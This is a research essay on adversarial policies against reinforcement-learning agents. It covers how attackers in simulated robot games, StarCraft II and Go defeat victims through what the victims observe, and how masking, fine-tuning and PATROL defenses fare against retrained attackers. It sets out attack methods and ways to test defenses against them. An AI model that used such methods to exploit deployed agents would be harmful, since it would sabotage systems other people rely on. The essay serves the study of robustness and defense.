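Hiding the attacker from the victim cut the attacker's win rate in You Shall Not Pass from 86% to 1%, even though the attacker could still make physical contact. Contact alone is therefore not enough for this attack to work.

This leaves open whether sight alone is enough and whether other attackers work the same way. Several later experiments help answer these questions because they prevented contact, counted it, or trained attackers to act when the victim was relying on seeing them.

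### Masking as a causal test

In a normal match, the victim sees what the opponent does. Masking hides the opponent's actions from the victim without preventing them, so the change in the win rate comes from what the victim sees.

We can test whether a hidden attacker's body still contributes anything by comparing it with a hidden opponent that does nothing, as the safe-rl-team did in its repeat of the experiment. Its masked runner lost 0.6% of matches to the attacker and 1.2% to a motionless blocker. If each figure comes from 1,000 matches, the difference is about 1.4 standard errors, so the attacker's movements gave it no measurable physical advantage. An ordinary blocker beat the same masked runner in about 75% of matches, so the test can detect an opponent that wins by obstruction.

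However, this attacker trained in matches where the runner often stumbled, so it had little practice against a runner that keeps advancing, as the masked one does. A blocker trained to obstruct from the floor might do better.

Masking shows that the attack depends on the victim seeing the attacker. One could test whether sight alone is enough by leaving the victim's view intact and preventing contact, for example by turning off collisions between the two robots in the simulator. Gleave and colleagues do not report such a test, but they do report that the attacker makes the runner fall "without ever touching it". If the robots never touch in a match, turning off collisions would not change the result. The attack in You Shall Not Pass therefore seems to work through sight without contact, although the researchers give no count of contacts to confirm that the robots never touch.

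### When sight and contact work together

The attack on the wrestler is harder to classify. The wrestler usually falls while trying to tackle its kneeling opponent. It has to see the opponent to go after it, but it may fall because it runs into a low, stable body.

When an attack needs both sight and contact, it makes no sense to ask what percentage of it is due to each. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a wrestler charges in 90% of matches when it sees a kneeling opponent, and that 95% of its charges end in a fall, so it loses about 86% of matches. If a mask stops it from ever charging, it loses none. If it can see its opponent but passes through it, it still charges in 90% of matches but might fall in only 10% of those, so it loses 9% of matches. Removing sight therefore prevents 86 percentage points of losses and removing contact prevents 77, which add up to far more than the original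 86.

Masking the opponent would produce the same sharp drop for this wrestler as for one that falls over just from seeing its opponent. The published results don't show which description is right for Sumo.

Attackers behave differently even within You Shall Not Pass. HumanCompatibleAI's *Better defenses against Adversarial Policies in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) contains code from an internship project that trained runners and attackers in turn, making each turn longer than the last. Some of the resulting attackers lie on their backs, do the splits, or sit and jump, and others knock the runner down with a hand. The project then matched the trained policies against each other and recorded the win rate and the number of contacts.

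One group of attackers won by tripping the runner, and their win rate depended largely on the number of contacts. The other group won without touching the runner. Gleave and colleagues also obtained attackers that trip the runner when they trained new ones against runners that had received additional training.

If an attacker wins without ever touching the runner, that is strong evidence that it works through what the runner sees, because You Shall Not Pass has no ball or other object that the blocker could use to stop the runner. Frequent contact is more ambiguous, since what the runner saw may have put it off balance before it tripped over the attacker. Contact counts can therefore establish that some attackers win by sight, but not that the others win by contact alone. Establishing that would also require hiding the attacker from the runner and checking whether the attackers that trip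 it still win.

### Unfamiliar sights and adversarial sights

The random and motionless opponents test whether any strange sight would have been enough. The table compares their win rates with the attackers':

| Game | Random or motionless opponent wins | Attacker wins | How an opponent that does nothing useful can win |
|---|---|---|---|
| You Shall Not Pass | Under 1% | 86% | The runner falls or stops before the line |
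| Kick and Defend | 30–50% | 93% against the median victim | The kicker falls, misses or runs out of time |
| Sumo Humans | Under 1% | 63% against the median victim | The victim falls before the opponent does |
| Sumo Ants | Under 1% | At most 12% against any victim | The victim falls |

Gleave and colleagues conclude that most of the victims are robust to unfamiliar observations unless an attacker has optimized those observations. The results in You Shall Not Pass support this well. A blocker lying on the floor is an unfamiliar sight for the runner whether or not it is the attacker, yet the runner almost always gets past the untrained blockers.

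The Sumo Humans result is less informative than it looks because the motionless opponent soon collapses. Unless the victim fell first, the opponent would lose most matches even if the sight of it badly confused the victim. The low figure in Sumo Ants is more informative because an ant can stay up without much control. Gleave told Filan that an ant doesn't fall over if it applies a roughly constant torque to its joints. A motionless ant can therefore wait for the victim to fall, but the victims hardly ever do.

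The case for sight is weakest in Kick and Defend, where untrained goalies may win because the kicker often misses anyway or because the sight of a collapsed goalie disrupts its play. Replacing the collapsed goalie with one that stands normally beside the goal, within the permitted distance, would help to separate these explanations. If the kicker failed just as often, the unfamiliar sight of a collapsed goalie would not be the cause.

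The attacker's 93% is at least 43 percentage points above any untrained goalie's result, so unfamiliarity is unlikely to explain all of its success. Some of the gap could be physical, since a goalie wriggling on the ground might stop a ball by accident. The safe-rl-team's masking results can't rule this out, because the mask itself disrupted the kickers.

A small calculation shows why random flailing might do so much less than deliberate movement. Suppose that one of the victim's torques responds to small changes in the opponent's position according to

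$$\Delta \tau = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\, \Delta x_i,$$

where $\Delta x_i$ is the change in the $i$-th entry and $w_i$ is the network's sensitivity to it. Let every sensitivity have the same size $w$, with some positive and some negative, and let the opponent change each entry by $\delta$ in either direction. An attacker that has learned the right direction for each entry shifts the torque by $nw\delta$. If the directions are random, the changes mostly cancel, and the typical shift is $\sqrt{n}\,w\delta$. With the 24 entries of a humanoid opponent, the attacker achieves a shift of $24w\delta$ and the random opponent about $4.9w\delta$, only a fifth as much. The real network isn't linear, and a humanoid can't change all 24 entries independently, but the cancellation should work in a similar way.

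Gleave offered Filan a more specific explanation of what goes wrong. During self-play, the victim learns to use anything about its opponent that helps it win. If the direction a goalie faces predicts which way it will dive, for example, the kicker may learn to step the other way. A goalie that twists its limbs into an extreme position could then make the kicker step too far and lose its balance. Gleave called this his best guess and said that he and his colleagues didn't understand the mechanism very well.

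The guess fits two other findings. According to Gleave, the OpenAI team that trained the victims had pushed one of them with random forces, and the victims coped well, so evidently not just any disturbance topples them. Gleave and colleagues also found that the attackers cause unusual activity inside the victim's network, but the random opponent causes activity that is nearly as unusual and still rarely wins, so the particular response matters more than how unusual it is.

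### Attackers that can't reach the victim

*Observed Adversaries in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lim and Soh, 2022) rules out physical contact by design. In its simulation, a robot has to carry two boxes to a cart while a human walks around on the other side of a road that neither may cross. The human's position does not affect the robot's task, but the robot observes it, along with its own position, the positions of the boxes and the cart, and the number of boxes that each of them is holding. These observations total about a dozen numbers, three of which describe the human.

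The robot earns 1 point for picking up a box and 2 for placing it on the cart, so the maximum is 6. It loses 0.005 points at every step, and the game lasts at most 500 steps. Lim and Soh trained five robots with PPO alongside a human that chose its actions at random. They then froze each robot and trained three attackers against it. Each attacker controlled the human and earned points whenever the robot lost them. Each robot and each attacker trained for 800,000 steps.

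All the robots scored close to the maximum alongside the random human. Against their own attackers, their average return over 30 games fell by up to 126%. The fall can exceed 100% because returns can be negative. A robot that delivers one box and then stands still until time runs out ends with $3 - 500 \times 0.005 = 0.5$ points, while one that never picks up a box ends with −2.5. In the worst pairing the average was roughly −1.5, so the robot must have delivered no boxes in most games.

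The attackers did this mainly by staying in a small area near the edge of the map, where the sight of them made the robot freeze. In a typical failed game, the robot stopped on its way to the second box and did not move again.

The experiment shows a case where sight is sufficient, which masking could not show. Much of the effect also seems to come from unfamiliarity. Judging by their scores, trained robots finish in roughly 90 steps. In that time, a human that picks one of six actions at random, only four of which move it, would typically end up only about 8 steps from where it started. A robot trained beside it would rarely see a human at the edge of the map.

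Lim and Soh tested this explanation by training new robots alongside a human that walked in one direction for 5 to 15 steps before choosing another. By the same rough calculation, this human would end up about 31 steps away if no walls stopped it. The new robots did not show the weakness, and the average return stayed between 5.27 and 5.60 in all 75 pairings of five robots with 15 attackers.

The new robots had not simply learned to ignore the human. They could easily have done so by setting the weights on the human's position in the first layer of the network to zero, but those weights stayed well above zero in both versions of the training. Lim and Soh suggest that the robots had learned to respond correctly to a wide range of positions, though they had not tested this rigorously. More varied experience thus protected the robots without a mask. A mask would have done little harm here, because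 the robots didn't need any information about the human, whereas the victim in the robot games needs to see an ordinary opponent.

Some attackers also worked on robots they had not trained against. One robot's average return fell by 6.05 points when it faced an attacker trained against a different robot. This suggests that the robots shared a gap in their training, and that the attackers were not exploiting only the quirks of individual networks.

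*Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes attacks that sound similar but provide much less evidence about whether they work through what the victim sees. The attackers are bystanders that take no side, placed near victims fighting a battle in the strategy game StarCraft II or driving in simulated traffic. In one battle, the victims' win rate fell from 96% to 0%. Their success rate fell from 100% to 12% on a simulated highway and from 72% to 28% at an intersection. But a neutral soldier takes up space on the battlefield, and a neutral car can block a lane or cause a crash. The training also rewarded the bystanders for delaying the victims. Without a test that masks the bystanders from the victims' view or a count of obstructions, the results could come from either sight or contact.

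### An attacker that controls only a message

Lu, Willi and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Cheap Talk*, went further than Lim and Soh and gave the attacker no body at all. Their attacker can only add a few numbers to the victim's observation. Writing $s$ for the true state and $m = f(s)$ for the message, they require that

$$P(s' \mid s, m, a) = P(s' \mid s, m', a) \quad \text{and} \quad R(s, m, a) = R(s, m', a)$$

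for every pair of messages $m$ and $m'$. The message affects neither what happens next nor the reward. The victim still sees the whole true state, so the attacker can't hide anything from it either. The victim could do perfectly well by ignoring the message.

Lu and colleagues prove that this attacker cannot influence a victim that stores its policy in a table with a separate entry for each combination of state and message. Because the message depends only on the state, the victim uses only one entry per state. If all the entries for a state start out the same, the victim learns the same behavior whichever message the attacker attaches.

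Neural networks lack this protection because they use the same weights in many states. For example, a network might have a single weight on the message and play a game where the correct action is to go right early on and left later. If the attacker sends the message 1 in both phases, training in the early phase pushes the weight toward "right" and training in the late phase pushes it back toward "left", so training in each phase damages what the network learned in the other. A table avoids this by storing what it learns in each phase in separate entries.

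The team tested the attack on victims learning four simple tasks, including balancing a pole on a cart and moving a robot arm to a target. Victims that received an adversarial message did far worse during training than victims that received only zeros. On the pole-balancing task, updates from early and late parts of the game conflicted, which is the kind of interference described above. When the team trained the sender to help instead, the updates reinforced one another and the victims learned faster.

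The method needs a lot of training. For pole balancing, it involved training about 8.4 million victims from scratch, which took two hours on four graphics processors. It also differs from the attack in the robot games because the message is present while the victim learns, whereas Gleave and colleagues' attackers had to find a weakness in a victim that was already trained.

One of Lu and colleagues' comparisons comes closer to that situation. They trained victims alongside a sender of fixed, meaningless messages, froze the victims, and then used PPO to train a new sender to steer them. In the robot-arm task, this sender could not gain full control. When an earlier sender had manipulated the victim's training, later senders achieved close to full control and could direct the arm to a target they chose. So an attacker can control a victim through an observation channel with no physical effects,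 but in that task it needed access to the victim's training to exploit the channel fully.

As a first defense, Lu and colleagues recommend using knowledge of the task to filter out information that an attacker might control, which is another form of masking. Filtering out a message that is useless by definition does not hurt the agent's performance. But such inputs are hard to identify in practice, because a message that depends on the state also contains information about it and so may look relevant.

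### Training attackers to exploit the victim's attention

Wu and colleagues approached the observation route from the attacker's side. They reasoned that an attacker should do best by changing its movements when the victim's decisions depend most on them. To the usual PPO objective they added a term that can be written as

$$\lambda \left( \lVert \hat a_\nu - a_\nu \rVert - \lVert \hat o_\nu - o_\nu \rVert \right).$$

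The first part measures how much a change in the attacker's behavior would alter the victim's next action, and the second measures how much it would alter the victim's observation. The attacker gets the most reward when a small change in the victim's observation causes a large change in its action. This favors attacking through sight rather than contact, because a collision would jolt the victim's body and so change many entries of its observation at once.

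The weight $\lambda$ represents how much attention the victim pays to the attacker. To calculate it, Wu and colleagues trained a second network to imitate the victim and measured how sensitive its actions were to each input. They then gave this network an observation containing only the entries about the attacker, scaled by their importance, with everything else set to zero. If the network's action stayed close to the original one, the decision depended largely on those entries, and $\lambda$ was high. The masking test does the opposite, removing the opponent's entries and keeping the rest.

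In You Shall Not Pass, the average results over eight training runs were:

| Weight on the added term | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|
| No added term (the original attack) | About 50% |
| Constant | About 50% |
| Based on the victim's attention | About 60% |
| Based on random importance scores | About 40% |

The added term did not help when its weight was constant, so the timing seems to matter. Three ways of measuring the victim's sensitivity all gave about 60%. Replacing the imitation with the victim's real network made little difference, so errors in the imitation were probably not limiting the attacker. The attackers reached a 50% win rate in about 11 million steps, compared with 20 million for the original method.

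These results are only indirect evidence that the attack works through sight. The improvement is 10 points, and winning the match remained part of the objective, so an attacker that learned to trip the runner would still have earned its reward. Wu and colleagues did not hide the attacker from the victim or count physical contacts. They also tested the method in simulated Pong, where it won 100% of rounds, compared with 90% for the original attack. The paddles in Pong affect each other through the ball, and an attacker could win every round by playing well.

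### How many numbers the attacker controls

Gleave and colleagues attributed the humanoid attackers' greater success in Sumo to their control over a larger part of the observation. They had expected this effect partly because researchers had reached a similar conclusion about image classifiers.

In the linear calculation above, the greatest shift an attacker can cause is proportional to the number of entries it controls, so a humanoid should be able to cause $24/15 = 1.6$ times the shift that an ant can. That could matter a great deal if the victim is close to losing its balance. But an ant's greater stability, the confound that Gleave acknowledged, could also explain the difference between the two games.

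Filan suggested to Gleave that an ant could attack a humanoid. Adding the reverse pairing would vary the number of entries and the victim's stability separately:

| Victim | Ant attacker, 15 entries | Humanoid attacker, 24 entries |
|---|---|---|
| Ant | At most 12% | Untested |
| Humanoid | Untested | 63% against the median victim |

If an ant could topple humanoids by confusing them, the victim's stability would better explain the difference. If it rarely could, the number of entries would look more important, although an ant can also push and trip in different ways. Gleave liked the idea but said his team had used only OpenAI's released victims so that nobody could blame the results on poor training. Those victims had never faced a different kind of robot, so a fair test would require new victims.

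The number of entries is also a poor measure of how freely the attacker can use them. Humanoid attackers control 24 entries in all three humanoid games, but in Sumo Humans they have to stay off the floor. The attacker's win rate is 39 percentage points higher than the ordinary opponent's in You Shall Not Pass and 13 points higher against the median victim in Kick and Defend, but 8 points lower in Sumo Humans. The games' rules differ in other ways too, but the pattern fits Gleave's remark that more constraints seem to make the attack less effective.

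Lim and Soh's experiment shows that the attack doesn't require many entries. In the 2020 interview, Gleave had said that he expected the attack to be difficult in very simple worlds where an agent is just a point, because the attacker would have "an XY coordinate to play with" and little else. Lim and Soh's attackers had two coordinates and a count of boxes, and they still made robots freeze. Additional entries may still make a victim more vulnerable when everything else is equal, but removing most of the entries about an opponent would not necessarily make the victim safe, since the opponent's position alone can be enough.

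Even the number of entries is misleading for victims with memory, because a recurrent network responds to a sequence of observations. An attacker can exploit the order and timing of its movements as well as its pose at any one moment. Gleave described early experiments in which attacks seemed possible even in rock paper scissors, at least with some ways of training the victim. Each move in that game is one of only three options, but a victim that remembers the whole sequence faces a very large number of possible histories.

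## What an attacker who adapts can do to a blinded victim

The attacker that won only 1% of its matches against the masked runner had trained against a runner that could see its opponent. Gleave and colleagues do not report training an attacker against the masked runner. A different attacker might still beat it, so this result does not show that the masked runner is immune.

### Fixed and adaptive attackers

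A fixed attacker keeps the policy it learned before the victim's owner added a defense, while an adaptive attacker retrains against the defended victim. Masking doesn't prevent retraining, because the masked victim's policy still stays the same during the attack. The attacker therefore faces a one-player problem again and can use the original training method without modification.

*Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) criticizes nearly all proposed defenses for targeting one known attack. The attacker can respond by designing a new attack for the defended victim, which leads to a cycle of new defenses and new attacks.

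*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) gives an example from Go, where the first attacker exploited the victim's habit of passing when it should have played on. The researchers hard-coded a rule that stopped the victim from passing until passing could no longer change the outcome, and the attacker then lost all 1,000 of its games. But when they trained a new attacker against the defended victim, the victim lost all 1,048 games when it played without searching ahead, and still lost 95.7% of games when it searched 4,096 steps per move. Human amateurs can nevertheless beat the new attacker.

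Like the mask, the passing rule changed the victim's play without retraining its network, and it stopped the existing attacker almost completely. The victim would have looked safe if the researchers had stopped testing there.

Nobody seems to have trained an attacker against a masked victim. In *Adversarial Agents in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, the masked victims face only attackers trained against victims that could see their opponent. Guo and colleagues repeated the masking test in 2021 and state that their attackers also trained against unmasked victims. A search for later work found no exceptions.

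### The known worst case

The published numbers still put a limit on how safe the masked runner can be. Let $W(\alpha, \nu)$ be the win rate of opponent $\alpha$ against victim $\nu$. If we measure exploitability by win rate, it is the highest win rate that any opponent can achieve:

$$E(\nu) = \max_\alpha W(\alpha, \nu).$$

Any opponent actually tried gives a lower bound on $E$. The ordinary blocker wins 78% of matches against the masked runner, and the adversarial blocker wins 86% against the seeing runner, so

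$$E(\text{masked}) \geq 78\%, \qquad E(\text{seeing}) \geq 86\%.$$

Masking therefore lowers the known worst case by only 8 percentage points, although it lowers the original attacker's win rate by 85. An attacker who learns that the runner is blind can use the ordinary blocker without training anything.

We can't tell from these bounds which runner is safer in the true worst case. The masked runner's exploitability could be anywhere from 78% to 100%, and the seeing runner's anywhere from 86% to 100%. Masking might therefore lower exploitability by up to 22 percentage points or raise it by up to 14.

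The two bounds also reflect very different amounts of effort. The 86% comes from the best of five attackers trained against the unmasked runner, while the 78% comes from an ordinary blocker that had never trained against a masked runner. To match 86%, a new attacker starting from the ordinary blocker's policy would have to win about 36% of the matches that blocker now loses.

The safe-rl-team's repeat of the experiment reversed the order of the bounds. The attacker won about 70% of matches against the unmasked runner, while the ordinary blocker won about 75% against the masked one. By those figures, masking raised the highest known win rate against the runner by 5 points. Both studies used the same released runner network, so the reversal mostly reflects how good an attacker each team found.

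Training the attacker better can raise such a bound even if the victim doesn't change. Casper, Killian and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming with Mind Reading*, attacked 20 agents in a simulated soccer game. Some of their attackers could also observe the victim's internal activity. These attackers did as well after 5 million training steps as ordinary attackers did after 50 million, and they ended up stronger. A developer can use this method on its own agent, even if outside attackers cannot, to get a bound closer to the true worst case.

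### How a new attacker could win

Masking prevents an attacker from influencing the runner through what the runner observes, but a new attacker could still block or trip it, and this should be easier against a runner that can't react. The attacker could learn where the runner usually goes and put its body there.

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the runner's sideways position as it reaches the blocker follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5 units, and that a blocker lying on the ground trips any runner that passes within 0.8 units of its center. A blocker lying in the middle of the runner's usual path then trips a blind runner about 89% of the time. A runner that sees the blocker and aims 1 unit to the side trips about 34% of the time.

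A new attacker would also be free to win from the floor, which the ordinary blocker's training reward had discouraged.

Lying down is not enough, though, because the masked runner gets past motionless blockers and the original attacker almost every time. A new attacker would have to get its body into the right place. Training might fail to find such a policy, because a blocker that starts with random movements would almost never win at first and so would rarely earn any reward to learn from. But random blockers rarely beat the seeing runner either, and the original attack still succeeded. Starting training from the ordinary blocker's policy would largely avoid the problem.

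The masked runner still senses contact, so an attacker might also learn to nudge it in ways that make it respond badly. In Kick and Defend, the kicker still sees the ball, which the goalie can move.

The masking test by Guo and colleagues shows that some attackers beat a masked victim without any retraining. They replaced the victim's entries about its opponent with zeros and tested two attackers in each game. One attacker came from the original method. The other came from their own method, which rewards the attacker for increasing the gap between its own reward and the victim's. Subtracting the victim's combined wins and draws from 100% gives the attackers' win rates:

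| Game | Original method: seeing → masked victim | Guo and colleagues' method: seeing → masked victim |
|---|---|---|
| You Shall Not Pass | 52% → 3% | 74% → 2% |
| Kick and Defend | 55% → 3% | 86% → 6% |
| Sumo Humans | 35% → 32% | 47% → 33% |
| Sumo Ants | 9% → 5% | 14% → 13% |
| StarCraft II | 36% → 2% | 98% → 76% |

In the strategy game StarCraft II, the newer attacker still wins 76% of games against the masked victim. The older attacker wins only 2%, so the mask doesn't make this victim helpless. The newer attacker evidently depends much less on being seen. Guo and colleagues suggest that it may win by playing better, and describe how it learns to gather resources and build an army before it interferes with the victim. StarCraft II offers many more ways to play better than a short run to a finish line does, so we can't infer from this result how often a new blocker would beat the masked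 runner.

In Guo and colleagues' Kick and Defend results, the masked kicker wins 94% of its matches against the newer attacker, whereas the safe-rl-team's masked kickers could hardly score. The 94% is surprisingly high, because kickers in the original study often failed to beat even goalies that did nothing useful. Guo and colleagues do not explain the difference.

### What happened to fine-tuned victims

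Gleave and colleagues did train new attackers against a different defense. Fine-tuning means training an existing network further, in this case so that the runner learns to cope with the attacker. They fine-tuned one copy of the runner against the attacker alone. They fine-tuned another against a random choice of the attacker or the ordinary blocker in each match. The table compares both with masking, using the opponent's win rate in You Shall Not Pass:

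| Runner | Original attacker | Ordinary blocker | New attacker trained against this runner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, seeing | 86% | 47% | Not applicable |
| Masked | 1% | 78% | Not tested |
| Fine-tuned against the attacker alone | About 10% | Runner forgets how to play against it | Wins at least as often as the original attacker did |
| Fine-tuned against both | About 10% | 57% | Wins at least as often as the original attacker did |

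Against these existing opponents, fine-tuning on both works better than masking. It lowers the original attacker's win rate by about 77 percentage points and raises the ordinary blocker's by about 9. By the same calculation as for masking, it reduces the runner's overall losses if more than about 10% of its opponents are attackers, whereas masking's threshold is 27%.

Neither fine-tuned runner withstood an adaptive attacker. The new attackers lie on the ground and trip the runner, whereas the original attacker made the runner fall without contact. They also beat the original runner, so they weren't just exploiting weaknesses that fine-tuning had introduced. Gleave and colleagues found the change in behavior somewhat encouraging, because fine-tuning seemed to protect the runner from attacks that rely on confusing it. They proposed training victims for longer against a growing pool of opponents.

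The masked runner would probably be vulnerable to tripping too. The fine-tuned runners lost to tripping attackers even though they could see them, and a runner that can't see the attacker has even less chance of stepping around it. Masking also gives the attacker a reason to try physical contact, because the original attack no longer confuses the runner.

This doesn't prove that a new attacker would beat the masked runner as often. Fine-tuning changed the runner's weights and may have changed its gait, while the masked runner still has its original weights. The tripping attackers may also depend on the runner seeing them, for example by luring it toward them before they trip it. A first test could play these tripping attackers against the masked runner, which would require no training. If the attackers still won most matches, that would show the masked runner is vulnerable. If they lost,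 an attacker trained against it might still succeed.

Guo and colleagues found that fine-tuning can harm performance against ordinary opponents less than it did in the original study. When the extra training was an even mix of adversarial and ordinary matches, the runner won 59% of its matches against an ordinary opponent, compared with 60% before. But the protection didn't always extend to a stronger attack. In StarCraft II, a victim retrained against the original type of attacker avoided defeat in 87% of games against that attacker, but in only 4% against the newer one. The newer attacker had not trained against this defense, so a defense can fail against a stronger attacker even if that attacker hasn't adapted to it.

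### Later defenses and retrained attackers

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *PATROL*, tried to escape the cycle of defense and new attack by training victims toward a Nash equilibrium. They had found that retraining the victim and the attacker in turn was hard to bring to a stable result and left the victims vulnerable. At an equilibrium between a victim $\nu^*$ and its training partner $\alpha^*$, every possible opponent $\alpha$ satisfies

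$$W(\alpha, \nu^*) \leq W(\alpha^*, \nu^*).$$

No attacker can then do better than the training partner, so the partner's win rate is exactly the victim's exploitability.

To approach this point, PATROL keeps a small pool of policies for each player, two in most of the experiments. In each round, it uses PPO to train each policy against its strongest opponent in the pool. The paper proves that this process converges to an approximate equilibrium if the learning rate is bounded and the estimated value function is smooth.

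The researchers tested PATROL by training new attackers against each defended policy in six games, including the four robot games. They used both the original attack method and the one by Wu and colleagues that exploits the victim's attention. On average, the new attackers did no better than the victim's own training partner. Against victims trained by ordinary self-play, however, the original method produced attackers that won more often than the training partner. These tests are much more informative than a match against an old attacker, though a better attack method might expose a weakness that both of these missed.

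If a game favors one side, even an equilibrium policy for the other side may lose most of its matches. In You Shall Not Pass, one of the two PATROL players won only 24% of matches against its partner. A high exploitability, such as the masked runner's 78%, therefore has to be compared with what the best possible runner could achieve, which is unknown.

*Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tested PATROL outside the two-player games for which its designers built it. The attackers were the neutral bystanders described earlier. The study also tested CAMP, a defense against attackers who tamper with an agent's observations. The figures here are the victim's success rates:

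| Task | Defense | Without attack | Under attack | Attackers retrained against the defense? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft II, one soldier per side | None | 100% | 4% | Not applicable |
| Same | CAMP | 100% | 6% | Not stated |
| Same | PATROL | 98% | 82% | Not stated |
| Same | PATROL | 98% | 38% | Yes, with a different number of attackers |
| Driving through an intersection | None | 72% | 28% | Not applicable |
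| Same | CAMP | 82% | 44% | Not stated |

CAMP does almost nothing in StarCraft II and helps somewhat at the intersection. PATROL works well until the attackers retrain. The victim's success rate then falls by 44 percentage points, but the number of attackers changed at the same time, so we can't tell how much of the drop is due to retraining. PATROL's guarantee covers one attacker against one victim in a zero-sum game, so this drop doesn't contradict it.

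The same study also retrained victims against three attackers with fixed policies. The victims' win rate under attack rose from 0% to 80%, but their win rate without an attack fell from 95% to 35%. They might win less than 80% of games against an attacker that adapts. The runner that Gleave and colleagues fine-tuned against only the attacker had a similar loss of ordinary skill.

Work from 2026 supports testing with adaptive attackers, though in other settings. *Adaptive Cyber-Defense for Evolving Attacker Capabilities using Reinforcement Learning and Behavior Trees* (2026) simulates attacks on a computer network. Attackers that had learned by playing against the defenders did significantly more damage than attackers with fixed strategies. The results in *PolicyGuard* concern planted triggers, so they don't show how well its defense would protect an untampered victim from an adversarial policy.

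*Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) shows that even retraining the attacker may not be enough if its training settings stay the same. The researchers trained attackers with 432 combinations of settings against each of six defenses and picked the strongest 5% for each defense. These lists overlapped little, and settings that produced a strong attacker against one defense often produced a weak one against another. These attacks alter the victim's observations directly, but the same could be true of adversarial policies.

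Testing the masked runner properly would mean searching again for good settings for training the attacker, instead of reusing those that worked against the unmasked runner. It would also help to start some attackers from the ordinary blocker's policy, which already wins 78% of the time, and others from random weights. Each attacker would take only about eight hours to train.

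## How seeing less can help a player

The runner in You Shall Not Pass loses 86% of its matches to the attacker when it can see the attacker and 1% when it can't, so it seems to be better off knowing less. Gleave and colleagues contrast this with an idealized Bayesian agent, for which information never has negative value, and cite a 1967 theorem by the statistician I. J. Good. A Bayesian agent assigns a probability to every possible state of the world, revises these probabilities correctly when it learns something, and chooses the action with the highest expected utility.

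### Good's theorem

Good compared choosing an act now with making a free observation first and choosing afterwards. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, sets out the proof in a few lines. Let $K_i$ be the possible states, $A_j$ the available acts and $e_k$ the possible observations, and define

$$g(k,j) = \sum_i \Pr(K_i)\,\Pr(e_k \mid K_i)\,U(A_j, K_i).$$

This is the contribution to expected utility from the cases where the agent observes $e_k$ and performs $A_j$. An agent that chooses now must pick one act for all observations, while an agent that looks first can pick the best act for each one. The theorem follows because

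$$\sum_k \max_j g(k,j) \ \geq\ \max_j \sum_k g(k,j).$$

The left side is the value of looking before choosing, and the right side is the value of choosing without looking. They are equal if the same act is best whatever the agent observes.

In a made-up example with two states, a blocker stands on the left with probability 60% and on the right with probability 40%. The runner gets past it 90% of the time on the open side and 20% on the blocked side. The runner's blurry view of the blocker shows the correct side 80% of the time. The table gives the probability that the runner sees the blocker on a particular side and then gets through.

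| Where the blocker appears to be | Runner goes left | Runner goes right |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.168 | 0.448 |
| Right | 0.312 | 0.172 |
| Total | 0.480 | 0.620 |

A blind runner should always go right, which succeeds 62% of the time. A seeing runner can take the larger number in each row, and succeeds $0.448 + 0.312 = 76\%$ of the time. It can't do worse than the blind runner, because always going right is still an option.

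Now suppose the blocker learns to twist its body so that it appears on the correct side only 20% of the time. A runner that still heads away from where the blocker appears to be succeeds only 34% of the time, and would do better if it couldn't see the blocker at all. But a Bayesian runner that knew about the trick could still use the misleading view. It would head toward the blocker's apparent position and again succeed 76% of the time.

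Skyrms points out that the proof assumes the agent is certain that it will revise its probabilities correctly and then choose the best act. His counterexample is a "compulsive loser" who learns correctly from the observation and then picks the worst act. The runner that keeps heading away from the apparent position breaks the same assumption, though only because it follows a rule that used to work. The victims in the robot games are like this runner, because their networks turn observations into torques using fixed weights and do not check whether a different response would now be better.

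*Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) makes the same distinction for agents that use several sets of probabilities and judge each plan by its lowest expected value across them. Free information can have negative value for such an agent, but only if the agent has to act on it. A trained network with frozen weights has to act on what it sees, unless its training happened to teach it when to disregard its opponent.

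Good's theorem also requires that looking leave the situation unchanged. Skyrms illustrates this with a film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and lights it to check. In a game, an opponent may behave differently because it knows that the other player is looking. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) lists independence between acts and states among the theorem's conditions and notes that the guarantee can fail in games without it. The attacker learned its movements by playing against this particular runner, so a different runner would have produced a different attacker. The theorem therefore doesn't settle what happens when both sides can adapt.

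### Sight in a zero-sum game

In a zero-sum game, a similar argument works even against an opponent that adapts. Let $\mathcal{S}$ be the set of all policies for a victim that receives the full observation, and let $\mathcal{B}$ be the policies that take no account of the opponent's entries. Every policy in $\mathcal{B}$ is also in $\mathcal{S}$, because a victim that can see its opponent is free to ignore it. With $W(\alpha, \nu)$ again standing for the win rate of opponent $\alpha$ against victim $\nu$,

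$$\min_{\nu \in \mathcal{S}}\ \max_{\alpha}\ W(\alpha, \nu)\ \leq\ \min_{\nu \in \mathcal{B}}\ \max_{\alpha}\ W(\alpha, \nu).$$

Each side of the inequality is the exploitability of the best policy in its set. The opponent chooses after the victim commits to a policy, so the inequality accounts for an adaptive attacker. The best result the victim can guarantee when it sees the opponent is at least as good as the best it can guarantee when it doesn't.

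For the runner, ignoring the opponent doesn't even require a different kind of network. The first layer of a network like the runner's multiplies the observation by a table of weights, adds a list of constants $b$, and applies a fixed function $\phi$ to the result:

$$h = \phi\left(M_{\text{self}}\, o_{\text{self}} + M_{\text{opp}}\, o_{\text{opp}} + M_{\text{rest}}\, o_{\text{rest}} + b\right).$$

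Masking replaces $o_{\text{opp}}$ with $c$. If $c$ is constant, setting $M_{\text{opp}}$ to zero and changing $b$ to $b + M_{\text{opp}}\,c$ has the same effect. The result is an ordinary unmasked runner of the same size that receives the full $o_{\text{opp}}$ but ignores it, and it loses 1% of its matches to the attacker. Self-play could in principle have produced these weights, but nothing in training favored them, since they lose 78% of matches to the ordinary blocker.

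The original runner's 86% loss rate is therefore a flaw in what it learned. With different weights, the same network can see the opponent's position and still almost never lose to this attacker. Hiding the opponent helps the trained runner only because it removes an input to which the runner responds badly.

Gleave and colleagues describe a trade-off in which a larger observation space improves play against normal opponents but makes the agent more vulnerable to adversarial ones. This is compatible with the inequality, which compares the best possible policies. Real training covers only some of the situations a network could meet, and each additional input that an opponent controls adds situations that training may have missed. A designer who can't train the agent well enough to handle an input may reasonably prefer to remove it. The harm from seeing the input then comes from limited training,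 and it should shrink as training improves.

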